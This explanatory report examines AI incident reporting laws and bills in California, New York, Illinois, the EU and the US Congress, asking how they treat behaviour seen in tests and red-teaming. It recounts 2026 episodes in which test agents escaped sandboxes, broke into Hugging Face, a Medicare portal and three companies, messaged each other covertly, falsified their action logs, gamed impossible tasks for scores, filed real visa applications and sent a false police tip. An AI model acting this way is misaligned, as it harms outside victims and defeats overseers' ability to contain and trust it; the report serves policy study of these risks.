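# AI incident reporting laws: whether they should cover red-teaming and structured testing, and which bodies should receive the reports

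## What an AI incident reporting law requires

An AI incident reporting law requires companies that develop AI models to tell a public body when a model causes serious harm or behaves in certain dangerous ways. Nuclear power, aviation and medicine have long had incident reporting, but it is new for AI. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that in July 2025 only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI (models that can do many tasks, like those behind chatbots). California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and similar laws enacted in New York and Illinois start a year later.

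In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from isolated computers during an internal test of their hacking skill and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lawyers, officials and journalists disagreed about whether any law required OpenAI to report this. California's AI law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, read the exclusion more narrowly, because OpenAI had not designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company, but they thought that the law arguably required no report for other reasons. A Californian official told lawmakers in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission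 Local. Under EU law, Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, judged the break-in reportable, while Fischer and Presta (2026), in *AI Goes Off Script*, considered the point unclear. OpenAI did inform the EU's regulator.

### Incidents, near misses and tests

Much of this dispute is about definitions. Wei and Heim sort events by how far a danger has developed. A hazard is a condition of a system that could lead to harm once the system interacts with the outside world. An example is a coding agent (a model that carries out programming tasks by itself) that has an unneeded password to a live customer database. If the agent sends a command to delete the database and a permission check stops it, that is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. If the deletion goes through, it is an incident, an event in which an AI system caused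 harm or crossed a boundary set out in a law or guideline. Wei and Heim use "incident" more broadly to include near misses, as do some public databases of AI failures, but most legal definitions are narrower.

The line between a near miss and an incident is harder to draw in real cases. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes a test at Anthropic, another American developer, in which a model was supposed to fill out a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them and said that its systems were never compromised. This is a near miss if an incident requires harm, but it is an incident if crossing a boundary is enough, since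 the model acted on a live government site without instruction. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists the distinction between near misses and incidents among the questions that nobody has settled.

Structured testing is the planned examination of a model under set conditions, such as giving each new version the same hundred tasks before release. A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do. For example, a developer might give it a series of known software flaws and count how many it exploits. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave or fail, for example by inventing a cover story to coax a chatbot into explaining how to build a weapon. Either kind of test may take place in a test environment, often called a sandbox, which consists of isolated computers and accounts that the model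 is meant to stay within. OpenAI's test environment could reach the internet only through one internal service that fetched software libraries.

Internal use is a developer's use of its own models, including unreleased ones, for work such as writing the company's code. It matters because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, these models will often be more capable than any the public can buy, and may run with fewer safeguards.

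### The parts of a reporting duty

An AI incident reporting law has to specify who reports, what triggers the duty, how soon the report is due, what it must contain, who receives it, who else may see it, how the authorities may use it, and what happens to a company that fails to report. California's SB 53 is a useful example because its reporting section, which Counsel Stack reproduces, is short.

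SB 53 applies to frontier developers, which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 computing operations. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for staff at AI companies, that stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with yearly revenue above $500 million. The EU's threshold is lower, at 10^25 operations. Members of the public may also send reports to California, but the state has to review only those from developers. Other industries involve more groups in reporting. Wei and Heim describe a system for pesticides that includes farm workers, poison control centres, doctors, hospitals and most US state governments, because knowledge of the harm is scattered among them. Fewer groups can usually report how a model behaves during a test, since the developer may be the only one watching.

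The trigger is a defined term. In California, New York and Illinois it is the "critical safety incident", which Arnold and Llerena found that all three laws define identically. It covers four kinds of event, and three of them require actual harm:

- death or bodily injury after someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model
- death or bodily injury after a loss of control over a model
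- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth requires no injury. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is also the one with a testing exclusion, which exempts behaviour seen in some or all tests from the duty to report. The EU AI Act instead uses the term "serious incident", which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and serious harm to property or the environment. Sidhu and colleagues note that this definition excludes near misses.

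SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report an incident, counted from the day the developer discovers it, which may be long after it happened. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to report it to the police or another appropriate authority. The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign as a way of showing that they comply with the AI Act, sets deadlines according to the harm: 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

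The two regimes differ more in what a report must contain. A Californian report need only give the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. Signatories of the European code must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and set out corrective measures. They must also send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Arnold and Llerena list questions about the Hugging Face break-in that a Californian report could leave unanswered, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warning signs.

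In California, incident reports go to the Office of Emergency Services, and in the EU they go to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. Neither body publishes the reports. California's SB 53 exempts them from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated incidents.

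A use restriction limits how a report may be used against the company that filed it. The Commission's reporting template includes a mild restriction, under which filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out. A stronger restriction would bar a regulator from relying on the report when it seeks a fine. California's reporting section includes neither restriction.

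Penalties in California reach $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so smaller frontier developers must report incidents but don't face that fine. In Illinois the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. A state can fine a developer for failing to report an incident only if it learns of the incident some other way. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

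### Which duties exist

The table gives the position at the start of December 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Start date | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
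| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (US Congress) | Proposed | None | 7 days, as proposed |
| FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act, SAFE AI Act (US Congress) | Proposed | None | None in force |

The three state laws share what Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls a "core regulatory template", so a gap in one tends to appear in the others. California's law, SB 53, may still change. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that OpenAI asked the state in August to strengthen it.

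No US federal statute requires AI developers to report incidents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found none in September, and Fischer and Presta described the same gap on 30 November. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in the House in June, would make developers report to the Commerce Department when a model tries to evade control, gain unauthorised access or resist shutdown, with fines of up to $2 million, according to InternetUA's *У США хочуть зобов’язати AI-компанії повідомляти про небезпечні збої* (2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI before Congress, one of them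 still a discussion draft. Each would create a new regulator inside the Commerce Department.

The White House has moved faster than Congress, though without a statute. In October its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. Three federal agencies then published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

Older laws also require companies to disclose some AI incidents. Companies listed on US stock exchanges must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, and all 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. Merken and Scarcella conclude that a company that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear duty to disclose it publicly if there is no data breach, effect on investors, harm to consumers or industry-specific rule.

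### Other documents that developers produce

An incident report describes one event after it has happened. Developers also produce other documents that are easily confused with it. A safety framework, which SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish, describes in advance how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risks. An incident may reveal that a company broke its own framework, for which it can be fined, but the framework itself does not record incidents. A system card accompanies a new model and describes its abilities, limits and test results. SB 53 requires a transparency report for each new frontier model, and the law firm Goodwin (2025) notes that developers may publish it as part of a system card. Large developers must also send California a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.

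A vulnerability report describes a software flaw to whoever maintains the software, so that they can fix it. One episode can call for both a vulnerability report and an incident report. If a model escapes a test through an unknown flaw in a commercial product, the product's maker needs to hear about the flaw and the public authority about the escape.

### What the reports are for

Incident reports can serve emergency response, learning, enforcement and public knowledge, but each purpose calls for a different report. Article 73 of the AI Act creates a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems, and the European Commission gave a similar list of purposes for it: detecting risks early, ensuring accountability, enabling quick action and building public trust.

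An authority that has to contain an attack or warn the next victim needs a few facts within hours and can wait for the rest. Learning from incidents can take longer, but it requires candid reports about causes. It also benefits from reports of near misses and odd test results, where nobody was hurt and the evidence is often better. Enforcement requires a clear threshold, a named company and a record that will stand up in court. The public can learn from incidents only if someone publishes information about them, but developers worry that this would reveal trade secrets and describe weaknesses to attackers.

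Wei and Heim reviewed reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because the two goals often require conflicting designs. People will not volunteer their mistakes to an agency that may fine them. Wei and Heim suggest governments may need several systems, each with one goal.

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting requirements on which events are most likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks, and in return would accept slower deadlines for many events. They object to California's trigger partly because a developer must judge whether its model practised deception, and whether catastrophic risk has risen, before it owes a report, although the report is meant to help answer those questions. They also want some of the information made public, since outside experts did much of the early analysis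 of the Hugging Face break-in. A spokesperson for California's emergency office took a narrower view of the state's law, telling Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity incident.

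## Incidents during AI tests in 2026, and who was told

Between May and August 2026, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic went beyond the limits of their tasks in at least six episodes during training or testing. The developer ran the exercise in four of these, an outside contractor ran the test of Google's model, and the UK government's AI Security Institute ran the remaining one. The American state laws place the duty to report on the developer, so a contractor or public agency may see an incident first without having to report it, and the developer cannot report the incident until it finds out.

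At the end of November, Fischer and Presta found that no such escape had clearly met the threshold in the state laws. The public record therefore depends mostly on what companies chose to disclose, what victims announced and what journalists found out.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and customers could already use a version of it. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the most the models could do, and it relied on the test environment to keep them away from other people's systems.

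According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents first accessed the public internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face on 11–13 July. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one machine. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported. One agent copied a few rows from a private dataset into a public one.

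In updates to its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had also used exposed credentials to access four customer accounts on four services run by other companies. It found no effect on its own customers' data.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and on 16 July it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI's research systems, which the agents had also penetrated. While investigating that alert, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They asked Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

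The US government may have learned of the incident before OpenAI understood its own role. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only after the threat was over and the FBI had received an alert. The EU's AI Office judged OpenAI's report insufficient and opened an investigation.

OpenAI had received several warnings before July:

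- In May, agents in training runs began leaving one another messages in a shared software service, and some of them reached the internet. Around 26 May an internal team saw examples of both. On that day, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face, though OpenAI found no evidence linking this to the July break-in.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
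- On 5 July, after heavy agent traffic had knocked the software service out, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it.

After the July outage, OpenAI took the service offline, tightened its controls and told the software's maker, JFrog, about the flaw. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again a day later. OpenAI has since accepted that some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

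OpenAI's account of the weeks before the break-in mentions a vulnerability report to JFrog but no report to any authority. According to the account, responders identified the agents' message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not grasp its significance on 5 and 6 July. A law whose reporting deadline runs from "discovery" therefore has to specify whose knowledge counts as the developer's.

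### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study what the agents had done. They spent six days at the company between late July and mid-August. They received a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning.

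METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though agents recognised that it was outside their assigned task. The unreleased prototype was the main model involved. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher on the team, estimated in a summary of the same title that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

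The investigators traced the attack to faults in the test. Some of its tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that received one still looked for ways to get a passing score. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's statement of 21 July had said that the models broke in to obtain the test's solutions, which shows how easily an early report can be wrong about causes.

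METR found that agents researched ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts it assessed contained at least one false entry. The false entries were all small and easy to spot, and the investigators saw no agent succeed in editing the original record afterwards. Greenblatt added that agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans, which is relevant to the deception trigger in the three state laws.

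The investigation had limits that a compulsory one might not have. OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the effectiveness of the safeguards, the damage to OpenAI's own systems, the message boards seen in training since May, and the quality of the company's own inquiry. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published text, although METR said the company had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where noted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It also relied heavily on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read the transcripts.

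METR also acknowledged the pressure of depending on a company's invitation. It worried that its report might discourage other developers from bringing in outsiders, and said this affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stood by its conclusions. Even so, the public learned far more from METR's report and OpenAI's technical report than California's form would have required. Together, the two reports answered several of the questions Arnold and Llerena had listed in July.

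### Australia's Medicare statistics portal

The Medicare breach happened three weeks before the Hugging Face breach, but the public heard about it two months later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released to parliament in November.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal run by the government agency Services Australia. It retrieved public and non-public files and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information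 or credentials.

This may not have been a test in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) attributes the access to "internal training and evaluation" without separating the two. The agent had been assigned a research question, which did not call for hacking. This makes it a harder case for a testing exclusion than ExploitGym, where OpenAI had asked for hacking and failed to contain it.

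OpenAI found the breach only after the Hugging Face incident, while reviewing what it described as billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August. The company told Services Australia on 10 September, in an email about a "security vulnerability" sent to an address for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily inbox check, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September.

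After OpenAI's email, the news took nine days to reach the Prime Minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Some of the delay arose because OpenAI had presented the matter as a software flaw, so the message went to the staff who fix such flaws, and they first had to check that it was real. The agency also had no obvious channel for a foreign company to report that its AI had broken into a government system.

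Officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to. The government had made it public by 24 September, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the company's response (Coker 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI apologised four days later. It then named four agencies whose sites its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*) and set up an Australian taskforce on AI cyber risk.

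Gibson (2026), in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, described OpenAI's apology as an admission that the company had bungled its response. OpenAI accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its investigation. The company found the breach itself and contacted Services Australia without being asked, but it did so about a month after recording the breach.

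### Google's Gemini and three companies

In May, Google's Gemini model broke into the systems of three companies during a "capture the flag" exercise conducted by Irregular, a private firm that evaluates the hacking skills of AI models. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve a piece of information from a practice target. The target belonged to a fictional company that had the same name as a real one. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended.

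Gemini mistook the sites for part of the test, according to The Straits Times' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini stopped once it identified the companies as real. In the break-in at Hugging Face, by contrast, agents carried on even though they had identified the attack as out of scope. Gemini still broke into three real systems without their owners' consent.

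Irregular told the developers concerned in late July. Google confirmed the incidents on 18 September, when *The Wall Street Journal* was about to report them. Fischer and Presta note that Google told the public nearly two months after learning of the problem, and only when the newspaper asked for comment. Google said it had contacted the affected companies but did not say when. Neither Google nor Irregular mentioned telling a government.

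The same weaknesses in Irregular's testing had led to similar incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so they had different ideas about how tests with internet access should run. A contractor that works for several developers can see a pattern across incidents that is not visible to any one client. But a law that applies only to developers would at best produce a separate report from each client, and only after the contractor had told that client about the incident.

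### Anthropic's visa applications and the Philadelphia tip

In October, Anthropic disclosed unintended actions by its models, including 20 visa applications that a model filed on the real State Department site instead of a practice form. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about the applications.

The applications came in two groups, one in May and one in August. Either Anthropic had not noticed the first group by August, or it had noticed and had not fixed the cause. A report in May might have prevented the second group, but only if the company knew by then what its model had done.

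In July, another model under test sent a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the department in early October, and the press was reporting it by 9 October. The police criticised what they described as a delay of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip. A police tip line is open to anyone, so no computer system failed. The tip could have wasted police time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Cybersecurity reporting rules are not designed to cover that kind of event, although a model could cause it with only a web browser.

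Anthropic disclosed both episodes without a clear legal duty to do so. Voluntary disclosures like these can make a company look worse, because a developer that searches its old test records and publishes the results will appear to have more incidents than one that does not search.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests frontier models, often before release. On 25 July it began a routine evaluation of hacking skill, using practice networks built to resemble real ones. According to OpenAI's account of third-party evaluations, the institute told OpenAI on 3 August that models from OpenAI and another laboratory, which OpenAI did not name, had in some cases gone beyond the scope of the test.

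In this case, a government body ran the test and discovered what went wrong, and OpenAI learned of it from the government. Requiring developers to notify that government would have added nothing, but a report could still have been useful to authorities in the United States, where OpenAI is based. OpenAI responded by calling for clearer processes for notifying others about incidents in shared tests.

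### How long each disclosure took

The public learned of these events out of order. In July, Arnold and Llerena described the Hugging Face break-in as the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. By then, Gemini had entered three companies' systems and an OpenAI agent had entered the Medicare portal. Neither event was public, and OpenAI had not yet discovered the Medicare incident.

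Where the dates are known, the longest delay was usually before the developer learned of the incident. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia. If California's 15-day limit had applied, it would have cut the total by about two weeks, and a 72-hour limit would have cut it by nearly four weeks. Neither limit would have shortened the time before discovery, which depends on how closely developers watch their tests and how often they search old records.

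Hugging Face, a technology company with its own security team, is the only affected outside organisation known to have detected the intrusion without help. In the Medicare, visa and Philadelphia cases, the affected organisation was part of a government, so telling it also meant telling a public authority. The three companies in the Gemini case were private, and there is no sign that anyone informed a government about the case before the press reported it.

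All intervals in the table start from the event itself. The intervals for Google and Anthropic are approximate because the companies gave only the month for some dates.

| Incident | Who ran the test | Developer aware | Victim told | A government told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI | 8 days | 9 days by OpenAI; had already detected it | FBI within 8 days, reportedly; EU AI Office, date not stated | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) |
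| Medicare portal, 19 June | OpenAI | Up to 54 days | 83 days | 83 days (the victim) | 97 days |
| Gemini and three companies, May | Irregular, a contractor | 2 to 3 months | Date not stated | None reported | About 4 months |
| Visa applications, May and August | Anthropic | Date not stated | By October | By October (the victim) | About 5 months after the first filings |
| Philadelphia police tip, July | Anthropic | About 2 months | 2 to 3 months | 2 to 3 months (the victim) | 2 to 3 months |
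| Models from OpenAI and another laboratory, test begun 25 July | UK AI Security Institute | Up to 9 days (OpenAI) | Not stated | The UK government ran the test | Early August |

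## How laws and bills treat behaviour seen in a test

Where American laws and bills on incident reporting exclude testing, they do so only for particular kinds of event, and the exclusion usually depends on what the test was designed to provoke. The EU AI Act has a broader exemption for testing before a model reaches the market. In the three state laws, the testing exclusion has mattered less than the public dispute suggested. Most of the 2026 incidents would fall outside those laws even without it, because they caused no injuries and involved little or no known deception of the developer.

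### California, New York and Illinois

Three of the four triggers in the state laws (model weights, loss of control and catastrophic risk) apply only after actual harm. Arnold and Llerena object that governments would hear about such events anyway, and would want the information beforehand.

These harm-based triggers make no exception for testing. If a model escaped from a test and someone died because the developer had lost control of it, the developer would have to report the death, whatever the test was for.

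The deception trigger is the only one that can apply before any harm occurs. Under it, a developer must report when a model uses deception "against the frontier developer" to get around that developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and it must occur "outside the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

New York adopted California's definition of a safety incident through amendments to its RAISE Act. According to Sidhu and colleagues, an earlier version of the act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage.

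The scope of the exclusion depends on what "this behavior" means. The phrase most naturally refers to deceiving the developer, the only behaviour the clause describes, in which case the exclusion covers little beyond tests of deception.

For example, a developer might give a model a fake activity log and an incentive to hide a mistake, then watch whether the model falsifies the log. If it does, the developer does not have to report it, because the test was designed to provoke that behaviour. If the model instead falsifies its log during a test of its chemistry knowledge, the exclusion does not apply. The developer would then have to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

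Some summaries make the exclusion sound wider. Mission Local described SB 53 as covering incidents "outside of an evaluation". The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office shortens a nearly identical clause in a federal bill to "outside a designed evaluation". Either phrase would also exempt deception in the chemistry test. The statutory wording does not support that reading, because the words "designed to elicit this behavior" would then have no effect.

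It can be hard to prove what a test was "designed to elicit", because the developer usually knows best what the test was for and may have the only record of it. The developer could describe an open-ended red-teaming exercise as an attempt to provoke every kind of misconduct, which would exempt any deception that appeared. A test plan written before the test would make such a claim easier to check, but California's reporting section does not require one.

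The wording also leaves unclear when the "context" of an evaluation ends. Suppose a model in a deception test fools its monitor, as the evaluators expected, and then uses the opportunity to reach the internet and copy files from a stranger's server. The developer could argue that the deception happened in the context of a test designed to elicit it. A regulator could answer that the context ended when the model left the test environment.

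The clause may not cover deception in tests run by outsiders, because it refers to deception "against the frontier developer". A model that deceives a contractor or a government institute during a test has not necessarily deceived its developer.

A worrying test result may still reach California through the regular summaries of internal-use risk that large frontier developers must send the state. This duty, as quoted by the state's emergency office, Cal OES, in *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, does not exclude evaluations designed to elicit behaviour. But the developer summarises its own assessment, so the state may learn that the company considers a risk low without learning about the test result that raised the concern.

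### The FRONTIER Act

In July, Representative Jay Obernolte introduced H.R. 9925, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). As introduced, the bill keeps the states' deception trigger almost word for word, including the exclusion for "an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior". It drops the condition of death or injury from two other triggers, so any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any "loss of control" of a model would be reportable. Neither of these triggers has a testing exclusion.

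This could require developers to report many test incidents, but the bill does not define loss of control. On a broad reading, a developer loses control whenever a model acts beyond the limits set for it, so an agent that left its test environment for ten minutes would count. On a narrow reading, a developer loses control only when it can no longer stop the model, so an agent that halts as soon as staff switch it off would not count.

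The bill's wording offers some support for the narrow reading. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading control" of its developer or user, a different phrase from "loss of control", and courts often presume that different words in one statute have different meanings. The bill also lets a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security, make rules on several listed subjects, but the definition of loss of control is not one of them. Developers would therefore have to interpret the term themselves at first.

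The bill's reporting period would also start earlier than California's. A developer would have 72 hours to report after learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident had occurred. California allows 15 days from "discovering" the incident, and a company could argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until its investigation ends.

The FRONTIER Act includes a preemption clause, under which federal law would displace state law. The summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, so the bill's definition could replace theirs if it passed.

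### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has a longer list of triggers and a narrower testing exclusion. It would cover a model that tries to evade human oversight, deceive evaluators or operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access to systems. Because the bill mentions evaluators, deceiving a contractor who evaluates the model would count.

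The exclusion for this behaviour has three conditions, and a developer must meet all of them to avoid reporting:

- the behaviour was "elicited solely through an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior"
- the model "is not in production deployment"
- the behaviour "is not indicative of analogous behavior in deployment".

Evaluators might tell a model that they are about to shut it down, and the model might try to disable the shutdown command. If customers already use that model, the developer has to report the result. If the model is unreleased, the developer must still consider whether it would behave the same way after release. Developers run such tests partly to find out, so the bill requires a prediction that the evidence may not support. It does not specify how confident the developer must be.

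The trigger for model weights also refers to testing, but the wording is ambiguous. It covers a model that appears to be trying to copy out its own weights, or to help transfer them "outside of a testing environment". If this phrase describes where the weights are going, a tested model that tried to send its weights to an outside server would trigger a report. The same attempt would be exempt if the phrase describes where the behaviour takes place, because the attempt began inside the test.

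The bill would also make some successful test results reportable. It covers capabilities that could materially help an attack on important computer systems or the development of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, if the risk to national security or public safety could be serious. It also covers a model's ability, shown "when unprompted", to greatly speed up AI research. None of these triggers has an exception for testing. A developer might therefore have to report that a model had found a dangerous series of software flaws on a practice network, even if the test went as planned.

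The bill's near-miss trigger would require a report if a serious event was reasonably likely and only something unrelated to the developer's safeguards, such as a third party's action, prevented it. The trigger would not apply if the developer's own monitoring stopped the model, although the attempt itself might be reportable as an effort to evade control.

The table compares the triggers in the state laws with those in the two bills.

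| Event | State laws | FRONTIER Act | AI Incident Reporting Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of model weights | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without harm | Reportable without harm; includes credible attempts |
| Loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Reportable without harm; term undefined | No separate trigger, but attempts to evade control count |
| Deception of the developer | Only outside a test designed to elicit it, and with increased catastrophic risk | Same limits as the state laws | Reportable unless all three conditions of the exclusion apply |
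| Dangerous capability | No | No | Yes, including when a test reveals it |
| Near miss | Only through the deception trigger | Only through the deception or loss-of-control trigger | Yes, if only luck prevented a serious event |

The lists of reportable events in the state laws and these two bills refer to an "evaluation", and Moran's bill also refers to a "testing environment". Neither bill defines these terms, and none of the lists mentions "red-teaming" or "structured testing". Red-teaming for deception would usually count as an evaluation designed to elicit deception. A fixed set of biology questions would not, although it is structured testing. Under Moran's bill, even red-teaming for deception would lose the exclusion if the model were already on sale.

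### The federal guidance of October 2026

In October, three US agencies took a different approach by issuing voluntary guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from NIST (responsible for technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cyber defence), covers managing incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. Johnson's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) described it as the federal government's most detailed cybersecurity guidance on test environments.

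The guidance defines a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but they must be intended to define the task or preserve human oversight. The actions can occur during development, evaluation or use, and "may or may not affect an external party". An agent that broke out of its test environment but affected no one outside the company could therefore cause a control incident.

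"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take the action. The term excludes some behaviour seen in tests, but it applies to each action rather than to the test as a whole. If a red team tells an agent to disable a practice monitor, that action is instructed. If the agent then opens an account with an outside email provider that nobody told it to use, that action is uninstructed and could be a control incident, even though the red-teaming was authorised.

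Some tests tempt a model to break a rule without instructing it to. For example, an evaluator might leave a fake administrator password in a file and tell the agent to stay out of the administrator's account. An agent that uses the password has broken an explicit rule without being instructed to, so the guidance may count this as a control incident if the action is significant. The state laws' deception triggers would exclude the same result if the evaluator designed the test to see whether the agent would deceive its developer.

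The definition also refers to the "operator", so it can apply to a test run by a contractor or a government institute. It covers more than hacking, and the agencies' examples include unauthorised messages to outsiders, financial transactions and the movement of physical equipment. One event can be both a control incident and a cybersecurity incident. As Hoefer explains, the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target of a cybersecurity incident.

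A control near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so". Unlike Moran's near-miss trigger, this definition doesn't depend on why the danger passed. If a permission check stopped a coding agent from deleting a customer database, the attempt could count, even if the developer had installed the check for that purpose.

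The last three of the ten practices concern reporting: coordinating with affected parties, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The guidance does not legally require any of them. A compulsory version could produce many reports. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier companies think hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes may have occurred over the summer. The agencies recommend scoring incidents by severity, which could help separate an escape that reached other people's systems from a minor breach of a test's rules.

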